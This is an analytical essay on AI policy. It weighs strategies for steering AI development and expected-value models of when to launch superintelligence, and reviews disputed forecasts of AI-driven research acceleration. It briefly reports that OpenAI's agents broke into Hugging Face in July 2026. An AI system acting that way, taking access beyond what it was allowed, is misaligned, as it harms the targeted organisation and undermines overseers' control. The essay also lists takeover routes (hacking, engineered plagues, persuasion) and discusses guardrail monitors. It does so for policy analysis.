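Bringing the defence forward by a year roughly halves the risk, while slowing everything down increases it, because people spend longer exposed to the danger without a defence. This is a good argument for paying attention to the order in which the danger and the defence arrive.

However, it assumes that a year is equally dangerous whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly. That is plausible if the danger comes from a terrorist who already has the tools, but less so if it comes from developers releasing one poorly understood model after another, because a slower pace would mean fewer such models each year. If slowing down cut the yearly risk from 5% to 4%, the total risk would be almost exactly what it was at the start.

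The third row also slows the defence as much as the danger, which hardly anyone proposes. Amodei wants to slow frontier models while safety work continues, which is closer to the last row. Delaying only the danger by a year does as much good as accelerating the defence by a year. The example therefore counts against slowing all technology, but does not favour faster defence over a selective slowdown.

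Both remedies fail if researchers cannot build the defence until they have the dangerous system to study. If they need to study it for two years, delaying the system delays the defence too, and the risk stays at 9.75%. Some AI safety work may be like this, as Amodei complained that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Vaccines and air filters can be developed without the dangerous system.

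### Defensive acceleration

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, adds to Bostrom's principle the condition that defensive technologies should not give more power to a central authority. The name is short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin expects that where attacking is easier than defending, either a catastrophe will occur or a protector will take power permanently. People have less need of such a protector when they can defend themselves.

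He applies this to AI by asking how it could take over the world. It might hack computers, create a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another. The corresponding defences are secure software, clean indoor air and rapid vaccines, and tools that help people judge what they read. These would be useful even if no AI ever tried to take over, so work on them is unlikely to be wasted.

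Buterin says the criticism he found most compelling was that there may not be time to build all these defences. If AI matches human ability within three years and becomes superintelligent three years later, society cannot finish them first, and somebody will also have to slow the development of dangerous technology.

Buterin prefers legal liability, mainly for those who use AI, but also for companies that build it or offer it as a service. He would even consider holding the owners of hacked equipment liable, to give everyone with a computer worth hijacking a reason to secure it. In a model by the economist Joshua Gans, liability outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios, which gives this approach some support. But liability deters only those who expect to be around to pay and to be within a court's reach. Buterin concedes that it does not reach armies, which he considers the most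 likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

If liability proved too weak, he would support chips that stop working unless several international bodies approve them every week. Withholding approval could cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. So even a leading advocate of accelerating defence wants a way to stop AI. He regards both measures as stopgaps, since a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what only a supercomputer can do now.

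A more optimistic view is that ordinary progress already favours defence. *when technology goes bad*, an essay on innovation, points out that people who want to help others can seek collaborators openly, while those who want to do harm must hide. This is a good point about terrorists, but it applies less to AI companies, which develop risky systems openly, with investors and large staffs.

### Who would pay for protection

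Nielsen observes that markets supply safety very well when customers can see the danger and face it themselves. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year. The Comet never really recovered, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm falls on strangers, takes decades to appear or is hard to measure. For example, a company that prevents a pandemic has no way to charge all the people who stayed healthy as a result.

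Buterin wrote in 2023 that maximising profit would not steer technology in the right direction. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, replied that Buterin had not specified what changes to the market would do so. One candidate is a tax on risk, modelled on a carbon tax. It would discourage dangerous work, and the revenue could pay for protective work. Such a tax would be difficult to apply because nobody has a unit for the chance of losing control of AI that a government could count as it counts tonnes of carbon dioxide.

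Buterin's later essay is mostly about how to distribute money. Under quadratic funding, which he helped to develop, a central pool tops up donations in a way that rewards projects with many small donors. He accepts the criticism that this becomes a popularity contest and neglects obscure software that other projects depend on. His newer scheme asks jurors which of two projects contributed more to a result, and has competing AI models extend their judgments to thousands of other projects. These are sensible ways to spend a fund, but someone still has to provide the money.

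Solar power suggests that governments can sometimes make a substitute competitive by supporting it early. Sandberg notes that the price of solar panels falls by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubles. Five doublings cut the price by about two thirds, so a product that needs public support at first can later sell without it. It is an open question whether AI has a substitute that could become competitive in this way.

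### AI that explains but does not act

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues think much of the danger from AI comes from building agents that pursue goals in the world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose an alternative called Scientist AI, which would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that explain the available data, and an inference system would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Developers would train it to explain the world rather than to imitate or please people.

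Scientist AI could help researchers, for instance by predicting the result of an experiment. It could also act as a guardrail for an agent. Before each of the agent's actions, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a separate mechanism would block it if the probability was above a threshold.

If Bengio's proposal for a question-answering system without goals worked, it would remove the main reason to fear loss of control, because such a system would have no reason to deceive anyone or resist being switched off. But a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most probably achieve some goal and having a program carry out each answer. The proposal therefore needs rules about how people use the system as well as a good design.

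Misuse is a separate problem. Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that the amount of power a system confers matters most, whether it has an operator or operates itself. A doomsday cult could do great damage with an AI that only answered its questions truthfully. Scientist AI would need to refuse some questions, and its developers would have to decide which.

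### AI that complements workers

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson want to steer AI for a different reason. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that new technology raises most people's living standards only when it makes workers more useful or creates new tasks for them. For example, a diagnostic tool can make a nurse more useful by letting her treat conditions she used to refer to a doctor, while a system that just replaces a telephone operator may save the employer a little money and do nothing for workers. They argue that firms automate too much, partly because the US tax system favours equipment over labour. They recommend taxing the two more equally and subsidising tools that complement workers.

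*Steering Technological Progress*, by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, compares steering technology with letting firms build whatever is most productive and compensating the losers. In their model, steering is more valuable the worse a country is at redistributing income, because workers then depend more on wages. As technology reduces the value of labour, steering at first becomes more worthwhile, but past a certain point it becomes less so, and governments do better to redistribute. Steering AI towards workers therefore makes most sense if AI remains a tool that most people can use productively. If AI can soon do nearly everything more cheaply than people can, subsidising jobs would only delay the need for another source of income.

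The main weakness of choosing to build AI that helps workers rather than AI that replaces them is that a single general-purpose model can do both. The model that helps a nurse this year may replace her two years later, and a government that subsidised the first use can prevent the second only by regulating how employers use the model.

### Building resilience instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that governments should try to control which models exist. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods. They expect this to give society time to adapt, and they recommend building resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, over trying to keep powerful AI in few hands.

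Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords, to show where defences belong. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a thief, so training it to refuse will either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Email filters and web browsers have more information to work with. Narayanan and Kapoor add that restricting AI to a few companies would make everybody depend on those companies' security.

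This is good advice about phishing, and it works even if people disagree about how dangerous AI is. The forecast of slow change is harder to rely on. A hospital needs years to adopt AI, but an attacker can use AI against it before then. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's readiness to use AI made no difference. A supporter of resilience can fairly reply that better security would have prevented the break-in. But resilience, like racing, depends on failures being small enough to recover from, and Bengio disputes that assumption.

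### When safety research also advances capabilities

Steering AI in any of these ways requires advancing protective work without advancing dangerous capabilities just as much. In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could do this for technology in general. He wrote, in a passage Nielsen reprints, that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate "the lions from the lambs".

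Reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard way of training AI models, supports his view. People choose the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm then adjusts the first model to give answers that the second scores higher. Paul Christiano and colleagues applied the method to deep learning in 2017, partly as safety research, since people often cannot write down exactly what they want but can recognise it.

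The method also made AI much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. OpenAI then used the method to build ChatGPT, whose success drew enormous investment into the industry. Nielsen and others think some safety work has plausibly brought superintelligence closer. In the worked example, research that brings both the defence and the danger forward by a year leaves the risk at 9.75% and gives everyone a year less to prepare.

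A related problem is the safety tax, the extra time, money or performance a developer gives up to build a system safely. If a company could finish a model in ten months and making it safe would take two more, the tax is two months. OpenAI's 2022 model did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, although the researchers found a way to reduce the loss. Companies readily adopted human feedback because customers liked the result, so the tax was low or even negative.

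Companies will adopt a safety technique that improves their product, but that technique is likely to speed up the race. Companies under pressure will be tempted to leave out a technique that only makes the product safer, even though it will not speed up the race.

Christiano defended the work on human feedback in 2023, arguing that it had only a modest effect on the pace of AI because others would soon have found ways to make models useful. He also argued that without it, people would have underestimated what models could do and then faced a more sudden jump. The claim that others would have done the work anyway is plausible for a simple method with large commercial rewards. It is a poor general defence, though, because any laboratory could use it to justify any research that its competitors might also do.

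Another reply is that the overlap varies. Tests for dangerous capabilities and better protection for model weights do little to make AI more capable, so governments and charities can fund that work with less worry. Governments can also require every developer to bear the safety tax, which removes the advantage of avoiding it, but this works only for developers the law can reach.

AI companies often say that they must build stronger systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen accepts this as a claim about aligning a particular system, but thinks it makes the world less stable, because other people will build equally capable systems without aligning them. He is right that one company's success would not protect anyone from a careless competitor, though it would make safety easier for any competitor willing to copy the method.

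Scientist AI is the most vulnerable to the problem of overlap. A good scientist and a good agent both need an accurate model of the world, so publishing the research could help the people Bengio wants to overtake. Tools for workers have a similar problem, because records of how skilled people use them may be excellent data for training AI to replace those people.

Resilience does best, because installing air filters or training hospital staff to work without computers doesn't make AI more capable. Some defences are less clear-cut, because an AI that finds security holes for defenders can find the same holes for attackers. It protects people only if they can repair their systems before someone else uses it to break in.

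## Weighing the gains of speed against the risk of catastrophe

Whatever developers build first, someone has to decide when to launch the most powerful systems. Expected-value models use a single scale to compare the deaths that a delay would cause with the chance that a launch kills everyone. For each option, the modeller multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total.

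### A break-even calculation for people now alive

Suppose a government can launch a superintelligence either today or in exactly a year. Let p be the chance that launching today kills everyone, and B the benefit to each survivor if the launch goes well. Launching today is then worth (1 − p)B to the average person. A year of safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe by d, but a share m of the people now alive die during the year and get nothing. Launching in a year is therefore worth (1 − p + d)(1 − m)B. B cancels out, and delay pays if

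d > (1 − p) × m / (1 − m).

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or about 0.73%. If launching today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts that risk by more than about 0.59 percentage points, to about 19.4%. This threshold is lower than the death rate because launching today might also have killed the people who die during the year of delay. If the risk is 80%, the threshold falls to 0.15 points.

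Waiting a year does more good than harm to people now alive if safety research in that year removes even one percentage point of risk, which is a low bar if the research works at all. But someone who thinks researchers will learn nothing useful until the system exists should expect waiting to remove almost no risk, and should therefore favor launching now.

The calculation leaves out people who are not yet born. It assumes that p and d are known, that waiting creates no dangers of its own, and that the launch is a single event that either kills everyone or benefits everyone, although AI might also leave people alive but powerless.

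It also ignores the year of ordinary life that people have while they wait. If launching today has a 20% chance of taking that year from everyone, waiting gains each person an average of 0.2 years. Waiting harms the 0.73% of people who die during the year, each of whom loses an 80% chance of a longer life. On these figures, if a successful launch would give a dying person fewer than about 34 extra years, waiting is better even if it doesn't reduce the risk. Most people who die are old, and curing their diseases without slowing their ageing would give them far fewer than 34 extra years. The case for launching at once therefore depends on AI making lives much longer or much better.

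### Counting future generations

The best-known argument about future people begins with the possible lives lost through delay. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) imagines that people will one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and estimates that it contains about ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. The loss would be far greater if computers could run simulated minds. To anyone who wants as many good lives as possible, this looks like an overwhelming argument for speed.

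Bostrom concludes the opposite. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay would last years or decades. A delay would therefore lose a tiny fraction of the future, while an existential catastrophe, one that wipes out intelligent life or permanently ruins its prospects, would lose nearly all of it. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, since ten million years is 1% of a billion. If the future lasts a billion years and p is again 20%, a year's delay only has to reduce the risk by about 0.00000008 percentage points to be worthwhile, roughly one seven-millionth of the reduction needed in the calculation for people now alive.

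The argument assumes that future lives will be worth living, that a life counts equally whenever somebody lives it, and that creating a happy person is good. Many people deny the last assumption because nobody is worse off for never having been born. But it is hard to avoid the argument's conclusion by giving future people only a little weight. If humanity stayed at its present size for a billion years, and a year of a future person's life counted for a thousandth of a year of yours, the future would still outweigh 1,400-year lives for everyone now alive by about 700 to one.

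A discount rate has a much larger effect. If each year counts for 1% less than the year before, an endless future is worth only about 100 times as much as the present year, and the argument loses most of its force. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting because it makes a person's suffering matter less just for happening later. They then have to accept that present people should make enormous sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A critic could take the ten-million-year delay as a reason to doubt utilitarianism.

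Even if future people count fully, a long delay could be the more dangerous choice, because a superintelligence might protect humanity from engineered plagues or nuclear war. Bostrom's advice to utilitarians, to minimise existential risk, therefore doesn't always favour waiting. The break-even formula still applies if m is the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity. If that chance were 0.1%, a year's delay would have to remove about 0.08 percentage points of risk to break even. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these dangers against each other. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, though he calls any such estimate very speculative.

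### Bostrom's model for people alive today

In 2003, Bostrom observed that someone who cares only about existing people cannot simply put safety first, because those people may need rapid progress to live long enough to benefit. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he turns this observation into a set of models. He rejects the usual comparison of launching superintelligence to Russian roulette and compares it instead to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, because a patient who declines surgery is still in danger, unlike someone who declines to play roulette.

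His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x is below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off falls to 33%.

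The startling 97% figure comes from a choice few people face, between building superintelligence and never building it. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban and think superintelligence would almost certainly bring doom, seem to favour building it eventually. He has a separate model for the practical question of how long to wait.

In the timing model, people die at a yearly rate m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5%, before the launch and at a rate m₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. The chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks by the same proportion every year, at a continuous rate r. If the launch happens after t years, the average person can expect

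E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years of life. The part before the plus sign is the time people live before the launch. The rest is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. The best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The columns below show how long to wait for different chances of catastrophe today.

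| Risk removed each year, as a share of what remains | 5% today | 20% today | 50% today | 80% today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits make sense when safety research moves at a moderate pace. If it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile unless the danger is extreme, and if it is very fast, researchers soon finish the work.

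The answers depend on assumptions about what people value, and a reasonable person could hold any of the views that follow. For a 50% risk that shrinks by 1% a year, the best choice in the table is to launch now. When Bostrom adds a 3% yearly discount, which makes centuries of extra life worth much less, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If he also assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, it is again best to launch now. If he also assumes that extra years are worth a little less the more of them a person has, the best wait is 4.4 years.

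The death rate matters at least as much, and the model overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. Its rate of 2.5% would mean about 205 million deaths a year, whereas Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million. The constant rate gives the right average of 40 remaining years but places far too many deaths in the near future. With the actual rate of 0.73%, the best wait for a 20% risk that shrinks by 10% a year rises from eight months to between eleven and twelve years. This is a very different recommendation, though the wait is somewhat too long because people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged.

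Progress in ordinary medicine would also change the result. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. If weaker AI systems could achieve it, people would have much less reason to rush to build superintelligence.

In a more elaborate version, safety research is fastest just after a superintelligence becomes available, because researchers can study the real system. In one scenario they remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. Bostrom therefore suggests an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching superintelligence quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

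This works only if developers can keep the system contained while they study it. The Hugging Face break-in showed that a system can cause harm without being on sale. If much of the danger comes from training and internal use, the pause comes too late to avoid it.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, classes the paper as AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That label fits the 97% cut-off better than the timing models, in many of which the best choice is to wait for years. Other readers objected to counting only existing people. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one complained that the paper should have been clearer about this assumption. The person who replied pointed to the subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, and added that governments usually consider even fewer people, since they care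 little about foreigners. Many governments do care little about foreigners, but that does not show that they are right. In another reply, the writer, apparently Bostrom, says he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct.

### Growth, income and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for becoming richer. He begins with an AI that makes income per person grow at a rate g while it is in use, with a chance δ each year of causing human extinction. After T years of use, income has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT).

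Another year of use brings growth of g and risks losing everyone's life. To compare them, he measures the value of a year of life, v, in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. People should keep using the AI as long as

δ × v < g.

As people grow richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money. Eventually they should stop.

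How soon depends on how fast extra income loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing can never rise above a ceiling. When γ is 3, each doubling adds a quarter as much as the one before.

Jones sets growth at 10% a year and the risk of extinction at 1% a year, so people should stop when v reaches 10. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a 33% risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, people should stop at v = 5, which they have already passed, so they should never start under either value of γ.

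His second model has no yearly risk. People decide once whether to adopt AI, and it either kills everyone immediately or works. Without AI, income grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting, depending on what AI delivers.

| How fast extra income loses value | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% and half the death rate | Infinite income at once | Infinite income and half the death rate |
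|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more wealth. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because extinction and disease both take away years of life, and a lower chance of dying from one can directly offset a higher chance of dying from the other. The economic argument for racing, that delay keeps people poor, is therefore considerably weaker than the medical one, at least if γ is around 2 or more, as economists commonly assume.

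Jones also finds that putting more weight on the future can raise the acceptable risk, which seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. If AI only makes people richer, the added weight lowers the acceptable risk, as one would expect. With infinite income and γ at 2, it drops from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because people in every later generation would live longer too. In a simpler example without discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan is worth up to a 50% risk of extinction, since it doubles the total number of years lived.

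The two works differ mainly in what happens if AI is not launched now. In *Astronomical Waste*, the future still arrives after a delay, whereas in Jones's second model, people who reject AI today never get it or the longer lives it brings. If they could have the same AI at a lower risk a century later, waiting would mean a century of shorter lives, a negligible loss compared with the lives of everyone who might live afterwards. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait while safety work can still reduce the risk.

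His model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases, but many people think extinction is worse because it also ends families, cultures and projects that would otherwise outlive their members. On that view, the acceptable risk is lower than these cut-offs.

### Which inputs change the verdict

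The quantity that matters most is the amount of risk that a year of work removes. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of each step to a stronger system. In his model,

hazard = (danger of the current system + danger per step × speed) × e^(−S),

where the hazard is the chance of catastrophe per month and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower development gives researchers more time to learn before each step. If they learn nothing, S stays at zero and slowing down only lengthens people's exposure to each dangerous system.

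In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research multiplies all later hazards by about 0.36, a cut of almost two thirds. He chose this figure to match a judgment by the AI Futures Project that strict regulation would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan writes that nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes. In Bostrom's table, with a starting risk of 50%, increasing the share of risk removed each year from 1% to half changes the best choice from launching now to waiting almost four years.

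Delay can also bring dangers of its own. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. For example, development could move into secret military programmes, or the authority that enforces the pause could become totalitarian. The break-even formula can include such dangers. If c is the chance that the delay itself leads to a catastrophe, delay pays when

d > (1 − p) × [1/((1 − m)(1 − c)) − 1].

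The 1% used for c below is only an illustration. The calculation that includes future people assumes a billion-year future and ignores the comparatively tiny loss from deaths during the year.

| Who counts | Risk of launching now | Catastrophe caused by delay | Risk a year must remove, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 20% | None | 0.59 |
| People now alive | 80% | None | 0.15 |
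| People now alive | 20% | 1% | 1.40 |
| Future people too | 20% | None | 0.00000008 |
| Future people too | 20% | 1% | 0.81 |

Counting future people changes the threshold by a factor of millions if waiting is safe, but by less than a factor of two if waiting carries a 1% risk of its own. People who disagree about whether future generations matter may therefore agree about a particular delay. Someone who thinks a year's delay removes two percentage points of risk should wait in every row of the table, while someone who thinks it removes only a tenth of a point should wait only if future people count and the delay is almost perfectly safe.

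The last column also shows why a government's method of slowing AI matters as much as the length of the delay. A six-week postponement by one company is unlikely to produce a totalitarian regime, but a worldwide ban with intrusive enforcement is more likely to, so the ban has to remove more risk to be justified.

### Do invented numbers help?

All these models can be criticised for making guesses look like measurements. Jones admits that his yearly risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up", and the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, where he is a senior fellow, describes his work as back-of-the-envelope maths. Yet raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes his advice from using AI for 40 years to never using it. Politicians can therefore make either choice look scientific by quoting only the result.

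Surveys of AI researchers do not settle how likely a catastrophe is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a study of competition between states, sets the chance at 15% and calls this an evidence-based estimate. Part of the evidence is a large survey in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. That result does not imply an average of 15%, and researchers' opinions about an event that has never happened do not measure how likely it is. The study does warn that such surveys involve significant uncertainty.

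Formal models can also contain mistakes. Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, extended Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported that his code had settled on a solution that was better than its neighbours but not the best overall. In the corrected results, pausing was optimal in some cases. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has a smaller error. For a risk of 95% that shrinks by 1% a year, its table lists an optimal wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.

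Defenders of modelling can reply that people who refuse to write down numbers still rely on them. When Andreessen calls the deaths from slower AI a form of murder, he assumes that the delay would prevent fewer deaths than it causes. Sanders, who demands that AI developers hit the brakes, assumes that doing so would remove more danger than it creates. Neither has to give figures that others could show to be wrong. Readers could find the mistakes in the two papers because the formulas and code were public.

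This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that avoiding arithmetic avoids assumptions. It is weaker against someone who thinks the models have the wrong structure, for instance because they leave out whether anyone may impose such a risk on people without their consent. More careful estimates of p and d would not answer that objection.

The models do not justify reporting an optimal delay to the nearest month, and Bostrom himself advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. It is safer to work backwards, as the break-even calculation does, and ask how much a delay would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. A government does not need to know whether a year of safety work removes two percentage points of risk or ten if both are well above that threshold. If its advisers' estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the model cannot settle the question, and the government needs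 some other rule for acting when the probabilities are in dispute.

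## Choosing when the probabilities are disputed

Informed people's estimates of the danger from AI differ by a factor of more than 100. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 AI specialists and experienced forecasters, in one group that was worried about AI and one that was sceptical of the danger. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptical group's was 0.12%. The groups spent weeks looking for the source of their disagreement, but neither moved much towards the other.

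Larger surveys don't produce firmer estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in 2023. The median chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Wording mattered even more for dates. The researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close because occupations consist of tasks.

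Some forecasts from late 2026 give far shorter timelines. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's figures and finds it plausible that AI research will be almost fully automated by the end of 2027.

### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

These short forecasts assume that AI will keep speeding up its own development. The best evidence that it has begun to do so is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

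METR relied partly on an index that combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. That left Anthropic's use of AI in its own research as the main candidate. METR also saw no shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would halt progress within a year, but it has little confidence in that finding.

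The headline figure is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low. Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gives those answers very little weight.

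Outsiders cannot check the rest, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removal, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That may well be true, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment.

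The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, accepts that AI helps to improve AI but estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A simplified version of the argument shows what this means. If every gain in capability leads to a further gain k times as large, an initial gain of 1 eventually adds up to

1 + k + k² + k³ + ... = 1/(1 − k), as long as k is below 1.

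Naam's estimate corresponds to a k between 0.1 and 0.2, so the initial gain grows to at most 1.25 times its original size before the process dies out. The process would continue indefinitely if k reached 1.

Noahpinion summarises Naam's other evidence. OpenAI's data indicate that AI can automate only short stretches of research, and each further advance needs much more money and computing power. He also saw no sign in September that overall progress was accelerating. METR's data, which include unreleased models, have since weakened that point, at least for Anthropic. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up but show that each unit of it costs more than the one before. They conclude from an economic model that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

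METR and the sceptics could both be right. A rate of progress that has doubled once may stay at its new level, but an explosion requires it to keep rising. *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, lists a one-time jump among the possible readings of METR's result, along with companies tuning their models to the tests. Progress has jumped before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best public models began improving 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to models that reason step by step.

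*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that the length of each round of improvement also matters. If the first round took 12 months and each later round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into 24 months, and capability could in theory grow without limit in that time. This cannot happen if every round takes at least a month, although growth could still be faster than exponential. Amodei's proposed waiting period would set such a minimum by law.

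The evidence supports a real acceleration at one company but does not show whether it will continue. A second doubling would count heavily against Naam's position, while another year at the present rate would be consistent with both positions. For now, a government cannot draw a probability from this dispute that both sides would accept.

### Four ways to choose

Suppose the risk from advanced AI is either low or high. The values in the table below are invented, and higher numbers mean better results. For simplicity, the table leaves out the option of a pause.

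| Path | If risk is low | If risk is high | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 100 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Pacing | 80 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Prohibition | 40 | 45 | 40 | 60 |

A person who maximises expected value, as in the models of Bostrom and Jones, needs a probability. If the chance of high risk is 10%, racing is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, pacing is worth 75 and prohibition 40.5, so the person should race. If the chance is q, the three values are

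racing: 100 − 100q; pacing: 80 − 50q; prohibition: 40 + 5q.

Racing and pacing are equally good when q is 40%, and pacing and prohibition are equally good when q is 40/55, or about 73%. The person should pace when q is between those values and prohibit when it is higher. Many philosophers and economists think this method is always right. They follow the statistician Leonard Savage, who proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they had probabilities. But his proof doesn't determine which probabilities to have, and a consistent person can still hold foolish ones.

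A person who follows maximin ignores probabilities and picks the path whose worst result is best. Here that is prohibition, which never yields less than 40. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls named three conditions that make maximin reasonable: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the guaranteed minimum, and would risk an intolerable outcome by choosing any other way. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner later built a precautionary principle on these conditions, adding that the threatened outcomes must be realistic.

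AI arguably meets the first and last of Rawls's conditions. It is much less clear that AI meets the condition about gains, because a person with an incurable disease may care a great deal about the difference between 40 and 100. Maximin also ignores how unlikely the worst result is, and the economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street.

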